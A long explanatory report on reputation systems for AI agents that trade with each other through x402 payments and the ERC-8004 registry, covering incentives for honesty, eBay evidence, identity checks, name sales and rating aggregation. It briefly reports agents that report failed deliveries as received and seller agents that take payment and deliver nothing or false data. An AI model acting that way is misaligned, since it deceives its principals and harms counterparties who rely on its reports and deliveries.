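# Reputation systems for AI agents that trade with each other

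## Why agents that trade with strangers need reputations

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to take actions, here buying and selling, without a person approving each step. It acts for a principal, the person or firm that keeps its gains and bears its losses, and it deals with a counterparty, the agent on the other side. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the security of such agents, also excludes tools that wait for a human to confirm each trade. A reputation system is a set of rules for recording how a party behaved in past deals, summarising that record, and showing it to whoever might deal with that party next.

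Suppose a freight company's agent is pricing a shipment and needs this morning's diesel price at a port where the company has never done business. An agent it has never met offers the figure for one cent. The buyer can't see the figure before paying, because it would then have no reason to pay. It may not be able to check the figure afterwards either, because it has no other source. If the figure is invented, the company could lose much more than the cent by basing a customer's quote on it.

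A purchase like this would probably use x402, a payment protocol that the crypto exchange Coinbase introduced in May 2025. It is named after "402 Payment Required", a long-unused status code in HTTP, the protocol that carries web pages. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) describes the steps. The buyer requests the data, and the seller's server replies with code 402 and its payment terms. The buyer repeats the request with a cryptographically signed payment attached. A third party, the facilitator, verifies the payment and settles it on a blockchain, generally in USDC, a stablecoin (a digital token pegged to the dollar). The seller then delivers the data.

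Payment clears before delivery, which favours the seller. *A402* (2026) points out that a dishonest or broken seller can take the money and send nothing. The seller can also send something false, and the payment will look exactly the same.

Careful buying solves part of this problem. *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026) tested twelve agent configurations on payment tasks. On the tasks with dishonest sellers, success rates were 100% for GPT-6.1 Sol, 96% for Claude Fable 5.2, 27% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 8% for the weakest configuration. Of 960 payment runs, 175 failed. The agent paid twice in 55 of the failures and paid more than the listed price in another 55. Only 12 involved wrong data, untraceable data or a failed delivery that the agent reported as received. A good enough buyer can catch a double charge by checking its own receipts, but it needs information from outside the deal to tell that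 a seller's data, such as a plausible diesel price, is false.

### Hidden quality and hidden action

The buyer doesn't know whether this seller has good data or is relying on a scraper that broke in March. Economists call this problem hidden quality, or adverse selection. The buyer also doesn't know whether a seller with good data will run the query this time or skip it and return last week's figure, a problem called hidden action, or moral hazard.

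When buyers can't tell good data from bad before they buy, good sellers may leave the market. Suppose accurate data is worth 1.2 cents to a buyer and costs 0.8 cents to produce, bad data is worth nothing and costs nothing, and half the sellers are bad. A buyer who can't tell them apart will pay at most 0.6 cents. The good sellers lose money at that price and leave, so only worthless data remains on offer. George Akerlof made this argument in 1970, and *The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) applies it to internet auctions. A record of past deals helps by giving buyers evidence of quality. If a seller's data is bad because its scraper is broken, buyers can read its bad ratings and go elsewhere, even if the seller doesn't know or care about them. Using a record to decide whether to deal, and at what price, is called screening.

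With hidden action, where the buyer can't see how the seller acts, a reputation record keeps the seller honest only if the seller expects a bad entry to lose it future business. A seller with a thousand good deals on its record has little reason to deliver on the next one if it plans to stop trading after that. A newer seller that expects to trade for years may be safer. A single score doesn't distinguish between these cases, so a buyer that treats honesty as a fixed trait, like having a working scraper, will misread the score.

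### When honesty pays

A little arithmetic shows how much future business it takes. Let a seller earn *f* per unit of business in each period if it deals honestly. Let *θ* be what it could steal per unit, once. And let *β*, a number between 0 and 1, be how much next period's income is worth to it today. An honest seller collects *f* now, *βf* next period, *β²f* the period after, and so on, which adds up to *f*/(1 − *β*). A cheat takes *θ* and, if cheating ends its trade, gets nothing more. So honesty pays when

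*f*/(1 − *β*) ≥ *θ*.

If *f* = 0.06 and *θ* = 0.7, an honest future is worth 0.06/0.05 = 1.2 at *β* = 0.95, well above *θ*, so the seller does better by staying honest. At *β* = 0.9 it is worth only 0.06/0.1 = 0.6, so the seller does better by stealing. The two options are equally good at *β* = 1 − *f*/*θ*, about 0.914.

A seller may have a low *β* because it is impatient or because it doesn't expect to stay in business. If *β* is purely the chance of still being in business next period, then 0.95 means an expected life of 20 periods and 0.9 means 10. One theft is worth about 12 periods of fees, so the first seller has enough to lose and the second doesn't. A period is best read as the time a seller can cheat before buyers find out. If they find out within an hour, the seller gets one hour's takings and loses all its later business. If they take three months, the theft is much larger relative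 to the business it destroys.

The symbols come from *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026), which has a more detailed model. Two of its features can change the simple result. The first is the cost of honest work. If doing the job properly uses up 0.03 of the 0.06, the honest future at *β* = 0.95 drops from 1.2 to 0.6, which is less than the 0.7 the seller could steal, so it cheats. The second is that the volume of business depends on reputation, so a better reputation brings in more fees but also gives the seller more to steal. These effects cancel when volume is constant, which is why volume doesn't appear in the formula, but they don't cancel when trade is growing or shrinking. At *β* = 0.95, a seller that expects to lose 5% of its business every period has an honest future worth only about 0.62, which is also less than 0.7.

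Most of the difficulty sits in the clause "if cheating ends its trade". Two firms that deal every week can enforce honesty by themselves, since the victim walks away and takes its future orders with it. Agents on x402 mostly don't have that kind of relationship. In payment records that Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Anduin*, collected, 136,646 buyers were active in the 90 days to 21 June 2026, and just 3,656 of them, under 3%, paid anyone at all in the following 30 days. About half of all buyer–seller pairs had a single payment between them. Put 0.03 into the formula as the chance that this buyer comes back, and honesty towards it is worth 0.062 against a theft of 0.7. (Some of these "buyers" may be one principal using several wallets, so the true return rate could be higher. It would have to be enormously higher to change the answer.)

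A reputation system tries to fix this by putting the seller's future business with all buyers at risk, so that cheating can hurt the seller even if it never deals with the same buyer again. For that to work, other buyers have to learn of the cheating and act on it. They also have to recognise the seller, which requires a persistent identity, meaning an identifier that stays with the same party over time and is hard to replace. If the seller can return under a new name, it can keep trading, and the sum above overstates what it has to lose.

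Resnick and colleagues describe a laboratory game by Gary Bolton, Elena Katok and Axel Ockenfels that tested whether knowing a stranger's reputation works as well as having a personal relationship. Buyers chose whether to send money, and sellers then chose whether to ship. When players could see how strangers had behaved with other people, both trust and trustworthiness rose, but neither reached the level found among people who kept playing with the same partner.

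### What reputation did for human traders

eBay in the early 2000s is a closer precedent for agent trade than it might seem. The buyer normally paid first and the seller shipped afterwards. Escrow, in which a third party holds the payment until the buyer accepts the goods, was available, but few people used it. After each sale the two sides could rate each other +1, 0 or −1, and every listing showed the seller's net score.

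Sellers with better scores often got better prices, but they may also have written better descriptions or answered emails faster. To separate these effects, Resnick and colleagues had John Swanson, a postcard dealer and co-author of the paper, sell the same kind of goods under different names. His established account had a net score above 2,000 with a single negative rating, and he opened seven new accounts with no history. He put together 200 matched pairs of postcard lots and randomly assigned one lot in each pair to his established name and the other to a new one. He sold the two lots in different weeks so that nobody would notice the pairing, and kept packing, postage and service identical.

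Two pairs were excluded because of a pricing error. In the remaining 198, 63% of lots sold under the established name and 56% under the new names. Buyers were willing to pay the established name 8.1% more. The estimate is fairly imprecise (the 95% interval runs from slightly below zero to about 18%), though it is significant in a one-sided test. The design also couldn't exclude Swanson's past customers. Those who had left him feedback made up 24% of the bidding on his established account and 11% on the new ones, so some of the premium may reflect their own memories of him rather than the public score.

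A second, smaller experiment found no clear penalty for negative comments. The researchers bought lots from three of the new accounts, left one or two negative comments on each account, and then sold 35 more matched pairs. Accounts with a clean record sold 46% of their lots and accounts with negative comments sold 40%, a difference well within chance. Prices showed no clear difference either. Their main guess is that buyers looked at the net score on the listing, which barely differed, and never clicked through to the comments.

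Cabral and Hortacsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, tracked a panel of eBay sellers over time and found that a typical seller's weekly sales grew by 5% before the first negative rating and shrank by 8% after it. Later negative ratings arrived 25% faster than the first and did much less damage. Sellers with lower reputations were more likely to leave, and just before leaving, sellers received more negative ratings than their lifetime average.

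This work is observational, so a seller who was already losing interest might have produced both the complaint and the falling sales. In the model from Cabral and Hortacsu's earlier working paper, which combines hidden quality with hidden action, the first negative instead leads to further negatives because it lowers the seller's reputation, leaving the seller with less reason to put in effort to protect it. The threat of a first negative therefore encourages effort, but receiving one reduces it. The burst of complaints before exit also fits a seller who has decided to leave and is exploiting what remains of a good reputation.

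The two studies conflict less than they appear to. One planted negative ratings on new sellers whose headline score hardly changed, while the other tracked sellers who already had sales to lose. Resnick and colleagues also cite an earlier finding by Cabral and Hortacsu that the share of negative ratings began to affect prices only after eBay started displaying it in 2003. Buyers responded to what they could see at a glance. Software can read every comment on a seller in a moment, so it has less need to rely on a summary.

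Resnick and colleagues don't say whether an 8% premium is enough to keep sellers honest, because they would need to know how much a seller can make by cheating and how many times it can cheat before its reputation is ruined. They also note that about half of eBay's buyers left feedback although they gained nothing by doing so, which looks like courtesy. Agents have shown little of this courtesy so far. Ramji and colleagues report fewer than 4,000 voluntary ratings in total on the main public registry for agents.

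### How much agents buy from each other

AI agents make a large number of payments. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports figures from the analytics firm Chainalysis for Base, a blockchain that Coinbase incubated. In mid-2025 the running total of x402 payments there stood at only about 1,500, and by the third quarter of 2026 it had passed 138 million. Developers load a wallet with stablecoins, and the agent spends them on live web data, computing power, code security checks, or questions to a more capable model. The median new wallet makes its first payment 18 minutes after its first deposit, down from 73 days in late 2025, which leaves little time to learn about a seller.

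Agents' payments are usually tiny. On the Base blockchain, more than 87% were for less than ten cents. Ramji and colleagues' records cover 66.1 million payments from 162,882 buyers to 50,390 sellers on 16 blockchains between 23 March and 26 August 2026. The median payment was one cent, and the total was $6.1 million. Card fees are too high for such small payments. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) gives a standard online card rate of 2.9% plus 30 cents, so the fixed part of the fee alone would be thirty times the median payment.

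Little of this activity can be confirmed as independent trade. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, traced 136.7 million x402 payments on Base, worth 44.1 million dollars, over 280 days to June 2026. They classed 21% of the payments as fictitious because the money went from a wallet to itself or round a closed loop. Another 64% moved between wallets in the same linked cluster, which could be sham trade or a custodian's internal bookkeeping. Only 187,861 dollars demonstrably reached a service that the researchers could name, and the true figure for independent trade lies between that and 20.3 million dollars. Supply also looks thin. The 25,163 listings in Coinbase's catalogue led back to 811 recipients, of whom only 249 had ever earned at least ten dollars. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026) reports that monthly payments peaked in late 2025 and had declined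 by May 2026.

The x402 payment system works, but the market it serves is small for now. Agents also trade outside x402. Mao and colleagues cite an unaudited figure of over 3 million dollars for deals on one agent platform, Virtuals, made without escrow or verification of the work.

A shopping agent that buys from an ordinary merchant can rely on a reputation that already exists, because the shop usually has a trading name, a bank account and years of customers. The merchant has the more pressing problem of finding out who placed the order and whether a real customer authorised it. Visa keeps a directory of verified agents, Mastercard lets only registered ones transact, and each agent's payments come from a legal entity's account. *Trust Me, I’m an Agent* (Birch, 2026) reports that purchases through Meta's Muse agent average over 200 dollars. By contrast, the seller of the one-cent diesel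 price may have nothing to show except a wallet address and a description it wrote itself, and no principal will sue over such a small sum.

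## What a rating is attached to

A rating could identify the diesel-price seller by the wallet that received the cent, by an entry in a public registry of agents, or by the company that runs the software. The choice matters because the seller can replace some of these much more easily than others.

*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that an agent's identity should link its operator, the web address of its service, its software version, its authority over a wallet, the tasks it may perform and the evidence of its past behaviour. At present different parties hold these pieces, and any piece can change while the others stay the same.

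### Keys, registry entries and principals

A wallet is essentially a private key, a long secret number. Whoever has the key can sign payments and messages, and anyone can check the signature against the wallet's public address. A valid signature proves that the signer had the key, but not who the signer is or whether the same party signed last month, because people can copy a key, steal it or hand it over. Software can make a new key for free in less than a second. Nobody can revoke a key, and although Circle, which issues USDC, can freeze the coins at an address, whoever has the key can still produce valid signatures.

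A registry entry gives the agent a number that stays the same when its wallet or web address changes. The main registry standard is ERC-8004, which went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026 and has since spread to other blockchains. An entry proves that one key currently controls the number, and the rest of the entry is the owner's own description. Replacing an entry is cheap because, according to Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Explorer*, a new one costs only the network fee, which is highest on Ethereum and far lower on chains such as Base. No registrar approves or removes entries. A marketplace can refuse to list an agent, but the number and its ratings stay on the blockchain.

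A verified principal is a person or firm whose papers somebody has checked, perhaps a bank or a card network. The checker issues a credential, a signed statement that links the principal to the agent's key. This proves that a named party accepted responsibility for the key on the day of the check. A cheat who wants a fresh one has to form another company, or borrow somebody's name, and pass the checks again. The checker can withdraw the credential, and the principal can ask for that if a thief takes the key. (The same power lets the checker decide who may trade, which comes up again below.)

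### Registering an agent under ERC-8004

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* describes how the deployed registry works. The owner calls the registry contract, a program on the blockchain. The contract creates an ERC-721 token, a unique digital token or NFT, and gives it the next free number. Whoever holds the token owns the entry. Each chain has its own registry, so agent 22 on Ethereum is unrelated to agent 22 on Base. An agent's full identifier therefore combines its number with the blockchain and the registry's address.

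The owner then points the token at a registration file, either in the same call or later. The file gives the agent's name and description and lists its services, each with an endpoint, the address where other software can reach it. It can also list the agent's entries on other chains, but the registry doesn't verify these links. Only 629 of 173,473 agents declared entries on two or more chains. A seller with a bad record on one chain can leave that entry out of its file on another.

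An owner can rewrite a registration file on an ordinary web server without leaving any trace on the blockchain. But IPFS, a storage network, computes a file's address from its contents, so any change to the file also changes its address. Liu (2026), in *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum*, could read only 72 registration files for the first 10,000 agents. Of those, 59 came from web servers, and two had disappeared when Liu returned to archive them. A rating from March may therefore refer to a description that no longer exists, or to a model that the owner has since replaced.

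The entry also stores a payout wallet address, initially the owner's. To change it, the owner must supply a signature from the new wallet, so nobody can claim someone else's wallet. When the token changes owners, the contract clears this address, and the new owner must prove control of a wallet before adding it. The ratings stay because they refer to the agent's number.

Quicknode warns that people often confuse the token's owner with the wallet the agent signs with. A buyer that checks only the wallet learns where its money goes but not who can rewrite the file or sell the entry.

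None of these steps tests the service. According to a later draft of the standard, published by Ethereum, the protocol can tie a file to an entry but can't guarantee that the advertised capabilities work or are harmless. The file can also list a website that belongs to somebody else. Cobo, a wallet company, describes a check in which the website hosts a small file naming the registry entry. This shows that the same party controls the website and the entry, which is useful if the website belongs to a known firm.

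### What the registries contain

Most entries have no visible service behind them. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* collected every registration on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026 and then tried to fetch the files.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| No address for a registration file | 53% | 9% | 37% |
| Valid registration file | 29.3% | 83.3% | 26.9% |
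| Valid file that declares an endpoint | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Entries owned by the top 1% of wallets | 58.5% | 12.1% | 54.9% |

Across the three chains, about 7% of entries had a valid file that declared at least one endpoint. The paper's abstract calls these endpoints "live", but the researchers don't report how many answered. Their closest test was whether a file would load from a standard ".well-known" address on the agent's website. It did for 1.9% of entries on Base, 1.2% on Ethereum and almost none on BNB Smart Chain. A working agent may not have such a file, so these figures don't measure the number of live agents either.

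Owners who leave the file address empty at first rarely add one later. Depending on the chain, between 1% and 13% of these entries later got an address, nearly always within a day. Reserving a name before the service is ready is fine, and the researchers don't propose to forbid it. They want a single standard test for whether an agent is live, so that search tools can hide agents that aren't.

BNB Smart Chain looks much better when measured by valid files, but more than half of its entries share one description, "AI-driven multi-chain trading agent with on-chain reputation". That description appears on 49,187 entries, almost all of them on that chain. A tool can produce any number of valid files if it fills in the form correctly.

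The Gini coefficient measures how unevenly agents are distributed among wallets, from 0 if every wallet owns the same number to 1 if one wallet owns them all. It is 0.733 on Ethereum, 0.708 on Base and 0.133 on BNB Smart Chain. The low score on BNB Smart Chain could mean that the agents have thousands of independent owners, or that a few operators used a new wallet for each agent. The second explanation is hard to rule out because tens of thousands of agents there share one description.

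High concentration of ownership is also ambiguous. On Base, an account associated with the platform Nookplot received 6,975 entries and passed 6,909 of them to separate addresses. Another project, Olas, keeps 605 tokens, each linked to a different service, in a shared contract. In such cases the registered owner is a platform, and a buyer who looks up the owner still doesn't know who runs the agent.

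Later counts are larger but don't clearly show more use. *The Web4 Agent Economy* counts 386,665 entries on 26 blockchains on 3 August 2026. Of these, 20,922 listed a service under the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to outside tools. The researchers traced a sample of this group to 605 wallets, of which 445 had sent at least one transaction since January. So agents that list such a service usually have a wallet in use, though that doesn't show that anybody uses the service. OB-David's forum study *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, which covers only Ethereum and runs to 9 June, found that 95% of agents had no recorded client.

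A buyer meets an agent because that agent is offering something, so it may never encounter the empty entries. They matter mainly because they show how cheap it is to register names. One transaction on Ethereum registered 182 agents, and an owner who does that will have many names that all look well established in a year.

### Know your agent

"Know your agent" is a play on "know your customer", the identity checks that banks must run on their clients. The phrase covers schemes for linking an agent to a principal with a verified identity. Card networks have developed these schemes furthest. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, introduced in October 2025, the agent signs its web requests, and the merchant checks the signature against a public key in Visa's directory. This lets the merchant confirm that a request comes from an agent Visa has approved and turn away software that imitates one.

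Ethereum developers are drafting equivalents. One contributor to the forum thread *ERC-8004* describes a proposal, ERC-8226, in which a verified principal gives its agent a mandate with a limited scope, an expiry date and a spending cap. Before a transfer goes through, the token's contract checks that the mandate is valid. The freight company could allow its agent to spend 50 dollars on data until Friday, and a payment on Saturday would fail even if a thief had the agent's key. This works only for tokens whose contracts run the check. Another Ethereum draft, *ERC-8126*, requires a verification provider to look up the agent's entry in the ERC-8004 registry, fetch its registration file and examine details such as the wallet and the endpoints.

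Governments are at an earlier stage. In February 2026 the US standards agency NIST asked for comments on how existing identity and authorisation standards could apply to agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a government-funded Australian report, still lists agent identity standards among the gaps. It distinguishes "federated" settings, where several organisations deploy agents under an agreed set of rules, from open environments with no central authority. A card network is a fair example of a federated setting. It can require verification for entry and expel members that break the rules. Nobody can do this in the open x402 market, so the value of a credential there depends entirely on how much each buyer trusts its issuer.

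If the diesel seller passes every check, the buyer knows that a registered company in Rotterdam runs the agent. The buyer still doesn't know whether the scraper broke in March, since a genuine company can be bad at collecting prices. Verification therefore does little about hidden quality, but it does more to discourage hidden action, because a company that cheats can't escape the consequences as easily as a seller known only by its wallet.

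Verification also lets a rating system attach ratings to the principal instead of the agent. The company then carries its record from one agent to the next and can't escape it by registering a new token. But this pools ratings for services that may have little in common. A thousand good ratings for a company's translation agent are some evidence that the company is honest, but very little evidence that its untested price feed is accurate. A sensible buyer would probably keep both records and use the principal's mostly to judge the risk of deliberate cheating.

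### What verification costs

Anyone can see payments on a public blockchain, but they are listed under addresses, not names. Once a public credential links an address to the freight company, the company's competitors can see which data sellers it pays and how often, and may be able to work out which ports it is pricing this week. An issuer can reduce this exposure by confirming only that a verified party is behind the key, and disclosing the name if there is a dispute. Buyers then have to trust the issuer to check identities properly, and principals have to trust it to keep their names secret.

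Verification also keeps some sellers out. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* attributes x402 payments on Base to individual agents where the data allow it. Among agents with any such payments, the median total received was 70 cents and the mean was $16.74, not counting payments through escrow or shared wallets. A five-dollar check would cost about seven times what the median seller had earned. A gatekeeper may also reject sellers because it doesn't recognise their country's official documents, or remove them by mistake. Sellers it doesn't admit can't sell in that market, however good their data are.

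In return, the buyer gets somebody to hold responsible, which is worth little on a one-cent purchase but may be worth a lot on a 200-dollar order. This favours letting unverified agents trade and letting buyers demand a credential for purchases above some amount, which is close to the principle in Ethereum's draft that security should rise with the value at risk. The weakness is that a cheat could steal a cent from each of a million buyers without any purchase reaching the threshold.

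### Buying a name with its history

An ERC-8004 token keeps its ratings when it changes hands, so its owner can sell a good record along with it. Making the tokens transferable was a design choice. The first draft of the standard, *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), gave each agent a number, a web domain and a blockchain address, and mentioned transferable tokens only as a possible future direction.

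Firms sell their names, and Steven Tadelis modeled this trade in *What's in a Name?* (1999). Some firms in the model are good at their work and others are bad. Customers pay before they see the result, and they can judge a firm only by the record attached to its name. Retiring firms can sell their names to new firms, and customers don't see the sale. Tadelis found that there is always an active market for names, and that there is no equilibrium in which only good firms buy names with good records.

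Suppose that only good firms bought good names. Customers would then pay the full price to anyone with a good name, and a bad firm could buy one and collect that price as easily as a good firm could. A good firm has a reason to bid more, because it can keep the name clean for longer, but also a reason to bid less, because it could build a clean name itself.

As an invented example, suppose a data seller with a good record gets 1.1 cents per query, an unknown seller gets 0.9, and a good seller needs 1,000 sales to build a record. Buying a name that already has a good record earns the good seller an extra 0.2 cents on each of those sales, so it will pay up to two dollars. A bad seller can never build such a record, so the name earns it an extra 0.2 cents on every sale until bad ratings ruin the record. If that takes more than 1,000 sales, the bad seller outbids the good one. The outcome therefore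 depends on whether a record takes longer to build or to destroy. Where ratings are scarce, both take a long time, and it's hard to say in general which is slower.

Trade in names can also give sellers a reason to stay honest, though. With the numbers used earlier for the value of honesty, a seller in its last period earns 0.06 by dealing honestly and 0.7 by stealing, so it steals. If it could sell a clean name for more than 0.64, and stealing would ruin the sale, it would earn more by staying honest. Tadelis developed this argument in a later paper, *The Market for Reputations as an Incentive Mechanism* (2002). The incentive works only if bad ratings arrive before the name is sold.

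Transfer records show that agent tokens change owners, but not that a worse operator has bought a well-rated agent and exploited its record. Liu recorded 1,961 transfers in roughly the first two weeks, involving 1,816 of the first 10,000 agents on Ethereum. But 82.6% of the transfers happened within 10,000 blocks of the first registration, or about 33 hours, when there was hardly any history to sell. The dataset has no sale prices, and Mafrur and Khusumanegara (2026), who analysed the same data in *From Agent Identity to Agent Economy*, point out that the transfers could be the work of human operators, scripts, marketplaces or infrastructure processes. Nookplot's 6,909 transfers on Base look like a platform handing out new entries to its users.

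An agent's record can still be useful after a sale, depending on what the buyer gets along with the name. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) surveys other token standards, including ERC-7857, which lets the token carry encrypted data such as the model's weights, and ERC-6551, which gives the token its own account, so that the agent's funds move with it. A buyer who gets the model together with the name may well deliver the same work as before. With an ERC-8004 transfer alone, the buyer gets the number and the ratings, and can put any software behind them.

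Customers in Tadelis's model couldn't see a sale, but an ERC-8004 transfer is public, so a careful buyer can look up the date of the last one and count only the ratings since then. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposal on an Ethereum research forum, blocks transfers altogether so that nobody can sell an identity to a successor that didn't earn its reputation. The ban would also stop an honest firm from passing its agent to whoever takes over the business, and it would remove a retiring seller's reason to stay honest.

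Neither remedy covers a sale in which the token doesn't move. The owner can hand over the private key, although the buyer then has to worry that the seller kept a copy. The owner can also sell the company that holds the key. A newer option is to sell an ordinary NFT that controls the agent's registration through an adapter contract, ERC-8217. The adapter's developer reports in the forum thread *ERC-8004* that the NFT marketplace OpenSea now supports it. If the ERC-8004 token doesn't move when the NFT is sold, the registry will show no transfer and won't clear the payout wallet.

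## From transactions to scores, and from scores to a decision

The freight company's agent has paid its cent and received a diesel price. The blockchain now shows who paid whom, how much and when. As *Agent-to-Agent Finance* notes, anyone who claims to have paid can point to the transaction hash, a code that identifies that one payment. The blockchain doesn't record the diesel price, because the seller's server sent it straight to the buyer's. Other buyers will learn whether the price was right only if this buyer tells them.

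### Publishing a rating

To rate a seller under ERC-8004, the buyer calls the reputation registry, which is separate from the contract that holds the agents' entries. The buyer supplies the seller's agent number, a value, and the value's number of decimal places (99.77 becomes 9977 with two decimals). It can add two tags, which are free-text labels for what the value measures, such as "quality" or "uptime". It can also add the endpoint it used, the address of a longer file, and a hash of that file, a short fingerprint that changes if anybody edits the file. Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Reputation Registry* (2026) explains that the contract takes the rater's address from the transaction itself, so nobody can post under another party's address without its key.

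The contract stores the rating's value, its number of decimals, its tags and whether the rater has withdrawn it. Everything else goes into the blockchain's event log, which search tools can read but other contracts can't. The longer file, which is optional, can name the task and include proof of payment.

The contract lets anyone rate an agent except its owner and the operators the owner has approved. The 2025 drafts were stricter. In both the first *ERC-8004* draft and the later one from Ethereum, the seller had to authorise the buyer's feedback when it accepted the task. This loosely tied each rating to a job, but a seller that planned to cheat could try to withhold the authorisation. The later draft also warned that fake buyers could still inflate a seller's reputation. The deployed version dropped the requirement, so cheated buyers can complain without the seller's permission, but people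 who have never bought anything can also leave ratings.

A rater can withdraw its own rating, but nobody can delete one. Anyone can attach a response, so a seller could show that it gave a refund. Quicknode's explorer leaves withdrawn ratings out of an agent's average and lowers its reliability score if there are many of them. (A buyer that complains by mistake and then retracts may therefore still do the seller some harm.)

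### What the numbers measure

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* counted 155,300 ratings up to 13 May 2026: 122,798 on Base, 29,444 on BNB Smart Chain and 3,058 on Ethereum. Ramji and colleagues reported fewer than 4,000, which is close to the Ethereum count and may cover only that chain. Few parties write these ratings. On BNB Smart Chain, 76 addresses wrote all the ratings, and Liu found that one address had written 645 of the 980 ratings for the first 10,000 agents on Ethereum. OB-David found that ordinary wallets give most of the feedback on Ethereum and that registered agents rarely rate each other.

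The standard lets a rater put any number under any tag. SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide* lists the intended uses. "Starred" is a quality score out of 100, "reachable" is 1 for yes and 0 for no, "responseTime" is in milliseconds, and "revenues" is an amount of money. A high number is good under some of these tags and bad under others. Actual use is messier still, as these examples from *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* show:

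| Tag | Blockchain | Ratings | Values found | Apparent scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| personality | BNB Smart Chain | 5,309 | 65 to 95 | out of 100 |
| review | Ethereum | 19 | 3 to 100, median 4 | some out of 5, some out of 100 |
| reachable | Ethereum | 268 | 0 to 65, median 1 | mostly yes or no, some scores |
| trade | Base | 2,946 | all 0 | yes or no |
| revenues | Base | 732 | 50 to 4,971 | amount of money |

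A buyer can avoid averaging revenues with quality scores by looking at one tag at a time, but the "review" tag can itself contain scores on different scales. Suppose one seller has a 5 out of 5 and an 80 out of 100, and another has a single 60 out of 100. Averaging the raw numbers gives the first seller 42.5 and the second 60, so the worse seller ranks higher. Under SATI's guide, catalogues should convert stars before publishing them, with one star as 20 and five as 100. If a catalogue doesn't, its five-star ratings appear as 5s, among the lowest scores on the registry.

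Explorers and developers have partial fixes. Quicknode's explorer counts only values from 0 to 100 under tags on its own approved list, and Nuwa, a modified version of the registry, forces every value into that range. Both keep dollar amounts from dominating the average, but a 4 out of 5 falls within the range, so it would still look like 4 out of 100. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* proposes an official list that gives each tag a unit, a permitted range and a direction, with the contract enforcing the range. Raters would then at least know which scale to use.

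The researchers also compared agents registered on several blockchains and found no significant correlation between their scores on different chains. Because the scales are so mixed, it's hard to tell whether the agents behave differently on each chain or the raters are measuring different things.

### Evidence of payment or delivery

Very few ratings come with evidence that a deal took place. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* looked in the files attached to ratings for a proof of payment or a reference to a task. It found neither for 98.7% of ratings on Ethereum, 99.3% on Base and, after rounding, 100% on BNB Smart Chain. The registry doesn't check the few proofs that exist.

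Buyers might have paid without attaching the proof. To test this on Base, the researchers checked whether each rater had ever sent anyone the kind of USDC transfer that x402 uses. Only 6.2% had, and they wrote 5.1% of the ratings. The other raters could have paid another way, but they bought nothing through x402 in USDC on Base during the study.

A rating without a payment can still be useful. A monitoring service can check every hour whether an agent responds without buying anything. In SATI's guide, buyers are expected to choose monitors they trust and filter ratings by the monitor's address. But a monitor can't judge the accuracy of a diesel price it hasn't bought.

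Evidence of what the seller delivered would help more than proof of payment. If the seller signs its answers, the buyer can put the signed answer in the feedback file, and other agents can later compare it with the actual price of diesel that morning. Such a rating would be much harder to dispute, but it would also reveal the data the seller is trying to sell, though yesterday's diesel price is probably worth little.

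The researchers want the registry to require each rating to link to a payment or task, or at least to count ratings with and without such evidence separately. A buyer that ignored ratings without this evidence would have to discard almost all the existing ones.

### Summarising the record

The registry's own summary is a plain mean. The caller lists the raters to include and may name a tag, and the contract averages their ratings. One extreme rating can ruin this average. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would bring that mean down to about zero but hardly change the median, the middle value of the list.

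The plain mean also doesn't account for the amount of evidence. A seller with one good deal out of one has a mean of 1, and a seller with 98 good deals out of 100 has a mean of 0.98, but most people would prefer the second seller.

The beta score corrects for this. With *r* good outcomes and *s* bad ones, it is

(*r* + 1)/(*r* + *s* + 2).

The beta reputation system assumes that each seller has a fixed chance of delivering on any deal and that, before there is any evidence, every chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. It then applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, to the seller's record. The result is a beta distribution, which shows how likely each possible chance now is. The seller's score is the average of that distribution, which in effect starts every seller with one imaginary good deal and one imaginary bad deal.

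| Record | Plain mean | Beta score | Probability that the seller's true rate is above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deals | none | 0.50 | 10% |
| 1 good out of 1 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 19% |
| 8 good out of 8 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 61% |
| 98 good out of 100 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 99.8% |

The beta score ranks 98 out of 100 above 8 out of 8, while the plain mean ranks them the other way around. The last column shows how much less certain the shorter record is. Gatta and colleagues' model uses one number for how good the ratings are and another for how much evidence supports them. A high score increases business more when it is based on a long record.

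A fixed chance of delivering is a strong assumption. Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026), in *Dissociative Identity*, point out that the original beta system (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) explicitly requires behaviour to stay the same over time. The diesel seller's scraper broke in March. If the seller had 98 good deals out of 100 before that and has delivered only bad data since, its plain mean doesn't fall below one half until the 97th bad deal after the break.

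Time decay gives recent deals more weight. A common version, which Gatta and colleagues also use, updates the score after each period by

new score = (1 − *λ*) × old score + *λ* × latest rating,

where *λ* is between 0 and 1. With *λ* = 0.1 and one rating per period, a seller at 0.98 whose scraper breaks falls below one half after seven bad deals. But the formula forgets bad deals as quickly as good ones. A seller with a perfect score that cheats once drops to 0.90, and 22 good deals later it is back at 0.99. A larger *λ* catches a broken scraper sooner and forgives a theft sooner.

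Some versions use a sharp cut-off between recent and older ratings. Sample code on the *ERC-8004* page of the documentation for Monad, another blockchain, gives the ten latest ratings 70% of the weight and all earlier ones 30%. For a seller with 1,010 ratings, each of the latest ten then counts about 233 times as much as each older one. This weighting suits a service that changes often, but it is a poor choice if a seller can arrange ten friendly ratings.

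### Silence, retaliation and inflation

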